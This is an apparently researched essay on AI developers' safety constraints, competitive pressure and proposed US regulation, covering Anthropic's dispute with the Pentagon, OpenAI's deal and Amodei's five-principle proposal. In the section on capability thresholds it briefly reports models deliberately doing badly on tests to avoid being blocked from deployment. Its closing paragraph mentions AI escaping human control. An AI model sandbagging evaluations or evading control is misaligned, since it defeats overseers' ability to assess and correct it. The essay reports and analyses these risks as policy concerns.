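Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, listed the change among actions that made him ask what kind of company Anthropic is. Mowshowitz goes through the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The list also includes a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally, and Anthropic's comment, made after companies signed a White House accord in September, that "you can't do safety from second place".

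Amodei answered with his own list, which included the delay of Mythos, very aggressive filtering of biology requests, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices came at substantial cost, but adds that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

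Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, and no rule required it to. But other developers can't count on Anthropic to delay again. A firm promise is useful even to competitors in a race where each side stops only if it trusts the other to stop.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Customers can also press developers to drop constraints. By early 2026 the US Department of Defense was using Anthropic's Claude on classified networks for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. It then insisted that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models.

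Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Amodei's (2026) *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He left open using autonomous weapons later, but said that current systems weren't reliable enough and that the department had declined his offer of joint research to improve them.

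The department threatened to stop using Claude, to label the company a "supply chain risk", and to force the removal of the safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei pointed out that the label treated Claude as a danger to national security, while invoking the Act treated it as essential.

On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would apply the label. The formal decision followed on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the label covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, so the vast majority of customers were unaffected. He also offered to supply the models at nominal cost until the armed forces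 had switched to an alternative.

Anthropic's direct loss was small. Its July 2025 contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of what the company earned in the third quarter of 2026. The indirect loss is harder to estimate, because defence contractors who build Claude into their products must now choose between Claude and the defence department. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors who rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption.

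OpenAI took the work, reaching an agreement on the day Hegseth announced the label. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026) describes its conditions as "functionally identical" to the ones the department had just rejected, but the published passages match them less closely. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use the system for "all lawful purposes". The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This excludes little, because the Pentagon's directive permits fully autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them.

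OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the models. They run only in the cloud, which OpenAI says rules out putting them inside a weapon. The company also controls its own classifiers and keeps security-cleared staff involved. On 2 March it added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data, Amodei's main example. OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's and the government should not have labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. It also asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer.

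The careful supplier lost the contract, as the competition argument predicts, but OpenAI, which replaced it, still saw value in advertising its own limits. Outsiders can't judge how firm those limits are, because OpenAI chose which passages to publish.

Anthropic went to court over two designations made under different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that one was illegal and punished the company for criticising the government. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which labels Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing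 that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the department can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

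The two sides disagree about who should have control. Anthropic regards a restriction built into Claude as part of keeping AI within safe limits. The department thinks the same restriction lets a private company decide what a military system will do. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send it updates. OpenAI can also update its classifiers, so it might face the same charge if it had a dispute with the department. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company can keep a commitment to safety "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

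### What holds constraints in place

Amodei answers the claim that careful developers must give way with the "race to the top". In his November essay, he explains that this means showing that a responsible practice is possible, then using market pressure to make other companies adopt it. It doesn't mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Recruitment is his main example. He asks candidates who accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects some candidates name a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of how much the practice matters.

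The clearest recent success in spreading a constraint began in September, when Anthropic agreed to admit evaluators with employee-like access. Altman promised soon afterwards that OpenAI would do the same, and the White House accord recommended similar steps across the industry. But evaluators slow a company down only a little, and no rival has matched Anthropic's delay of six weeks or more. Competition for reputation may therefore spread constraints much more easily when they have little effect on a company's speed.

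Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals copy the race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top, and that Anthropic's idea of the top is still far too low. He sees no need to race to superintelligence, since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place. That concession is hard to reconcile with the comment that nobody can do safety from second place.

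Legal liability also pushes developers to keep constraints, and they have less choice about it. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would do $2 billion of harm to other people. If courts would make the company pay in full, the safeguard saves it $20 million a year on average, so it keeps the safeguard even if rivals don't. If the company has only $500 million to pay with, the safeguard saves it $5 million a year on average, and the company has a reason to drop it. Liability is therefore weakest against small companies and against disasters that would do more damage than any company could pay for, and it can't deter a disaster that would destroy the courts.

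Amodei favours fault-based liability, under which companies pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. Courts often consider normal industry practice when deciding what care is reasonable, so a precaution that becomes common can increase the legal risk for companies that skip it. But a company that relaxed its precautions because its rivals had done so could cite the weaker industry norm in its defence.

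Investors mostly push developers away from restraint. In September Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, observed that AI shares had fallen in the week after the heads of the big laboratories called for restraint. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he says he thinks each company sees a prisoner's dilemma and won't slow down without some assurance that its rivals won't take advantage. Two of the laboratories, including OpenAI, were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. But Sam Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering, which suggests that investors don't always get their way.

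### Who pays the tax

Christiano's distinction between reducing the alignment tax and paying it makes the remedies easier to compare. Reducing the tax is the only remedy that also works on a rival who ignores the law. Even a careless developer may use a published method that makes a model safer without making it worse. Refusal methods that now barely reduce a model's reasoning ability come close to this. Human review does not, because somebody has to pay for it.

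A developer that is ahead of its rivals can give up its lead to do safety work. Amodei thinks that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" and using the time for alignment could greatly reduce the risk, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. No single company has a lead that long. Giving up the lead also weakens the race to the top, which depends on having a lead.

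Governments or donors could instead provide the computing power for safety work, but developers can easily shift computing power between uses. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 6,000 of them for safety research. If the government lends it another 6,000 for safety, the developer can move its own 6,000 to capability research. Safety research is then no larger than before, and the subsidy has sped up the race. Funding only safety work above the old level would avoid this. Extra chips also help little with waiting periods or human review.

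The third approach is a rule that slows every developer equally. If each loses 20% of its speed, a leader keeps the same lead in capability, so the careful developer has no handicap. Two years of progress then takes two and a half, which gives everyone six more months for safety work. Of these approaches, only common rules could provide Amodei's extra year or two without anyone falling behind. Both he and OpenAI proposed such rules on 30 November.

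### Five principles and a shared yardstick

Amodei's essay proposes five elements for an American law on the most advanced models. The table is based on the accounts in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The last column is an estimate of where the main burden would fall.

| Principle | What developers would have to accept | Main burden |
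|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents | Staff time |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and government power to block a model's release, training or internal use | Delay if a model fails |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access, on the model of bank supervision | Loss of secrecy |
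| Speed limit | An initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors, except for safety work | Research time |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment above set levels of capability without matching progress in safety | Unlimited, until safety catches up |

The speed limit is the most specific and targets full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The speed limit has the same purpose as Anthropic's own 14-day rule, but a qualified agency could extend the wait.

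The earlier estimate for the 14-day rule also scales to longer waits. If a new model speeds up research by 20%, a developer that has to keep using the old one loses 10 days of progress in a 60-day wait and 15 in a 90-day wait. If the new model doubles the pace of research, the losses are 30 and 45 days. Since the wait would apply to a much more capable model, a developer might try to avoid it by making several smaller improvements instead of a large one. The regulator would have to measure the total gain over a year or so to prevent this.

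For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. Rodriguez compares such a cap to a limit on a car's fuel, which stops working once engineers build a more efficient engine. She cites DeepSeek, which in early 2025 matched the best American models while reportedly using a fraction of their computing power. Capability thresholds have weaknesses too. Researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly on tests when a good result would have kept them from being deployed, and a model that crosses a threshold already exists, so someone could steal it. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds and would let an agency set them.

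The other proposal came from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards allow progress to continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". They complain that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. In 2025 OpenAI had reserved the right to lower its own safeguards in response to a careless rival, and common standards would remove much of the reason to do so.

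They want to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model has a lower figure. OpenAI has published its own progress on this measure and calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, which helps rivals compare themselves. But it depends on the text that the testers choose, and a model that has seen that text in training will look better than it is. It may also miss later gains, such as those from reasoning training, which starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. OpenAI would also use other tests, which would have to catch such gains.

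The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the model. This is close to the concern behind the competition argument, because a developer could no longer gain an advantage over rivals under the same rule by giving up readable reasoning.

### Incumbents writing the rules

The most common objection is that the companies asking for regulation would benefit from it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and shapes it to its advantage. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, claims that the proposed evaluators would come from organisations that Anthropic, its founders and its investors fund or control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about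 aligning the officials who could switch it off.

Amodei would exempt smaller companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic had suggested limits in June, under which the rules would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company that grew past the limits would face the full burden at once. Even if every covered company paid the same amount, the rules could handicap newcomers, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of their revenue than of the leaders'. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 10% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026.

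Anthropic's critics have a more specific piece of evidence in a draft bill that the company shared with Congress and that leaked in the autumn. It would have overridden much state law, and Calvin thought it also set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. But in his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should set a minimum that states are free to exceed in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with all of these positions. The text of an actual bill would be a better test of Anthropic's intentions than either document.

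Hot Air overstates the objection, since Amodei's plan allows government agencies to do the testing. But evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate for access and for permission to publish, as METR did at Anthropic. A law that gave evaluators a right to publish, and paid them from public funds or an industry levy, would address this dependence better than excluding Anthropic from the drafting.

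Others think the rules would be too weak. Representative Greg Casar responded to the essay by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would also put the same burden on every American competitor, and it would take away what they are competing for.

### Rivals outside the rules

An American law can't bind China, and the United States currently has no such law. Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi Jinping called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies".

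The Chinese reaction has some basis in the proposal, which combines a slowdown at home with tighter controls on chips and on remote access to data centres. The New Indian Express sees a tension between slowing down and trying to widen the lead. It cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it is short of chips. If the model is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing would do more to encourage restraint than export controls. The controls could still delay a follower that never becomes afraid.

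Any agreement would also need a way to verify compliance. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which other countries couldn't reliably detect. From outside, a data centre training a successor model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Inspectors would need access to the computing logs inside, and a government in a race has good reasons to refuse that access.

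An AI outside human control wouldn't obey a waiting period or apply for a licence, so the rules could only work in advance, by binding the companies that might lose control of it. According to Hot Air's summary, Amodei's plan would have testers attack a developer's defences against the theft of its model weights. The agency he proposes could also stop a company from using a model internally if the risk of losing control was too high. These checks would cover only the largest American developers, so a model could still escape from a smaller company or a foreign laboratory that had faced none of them.
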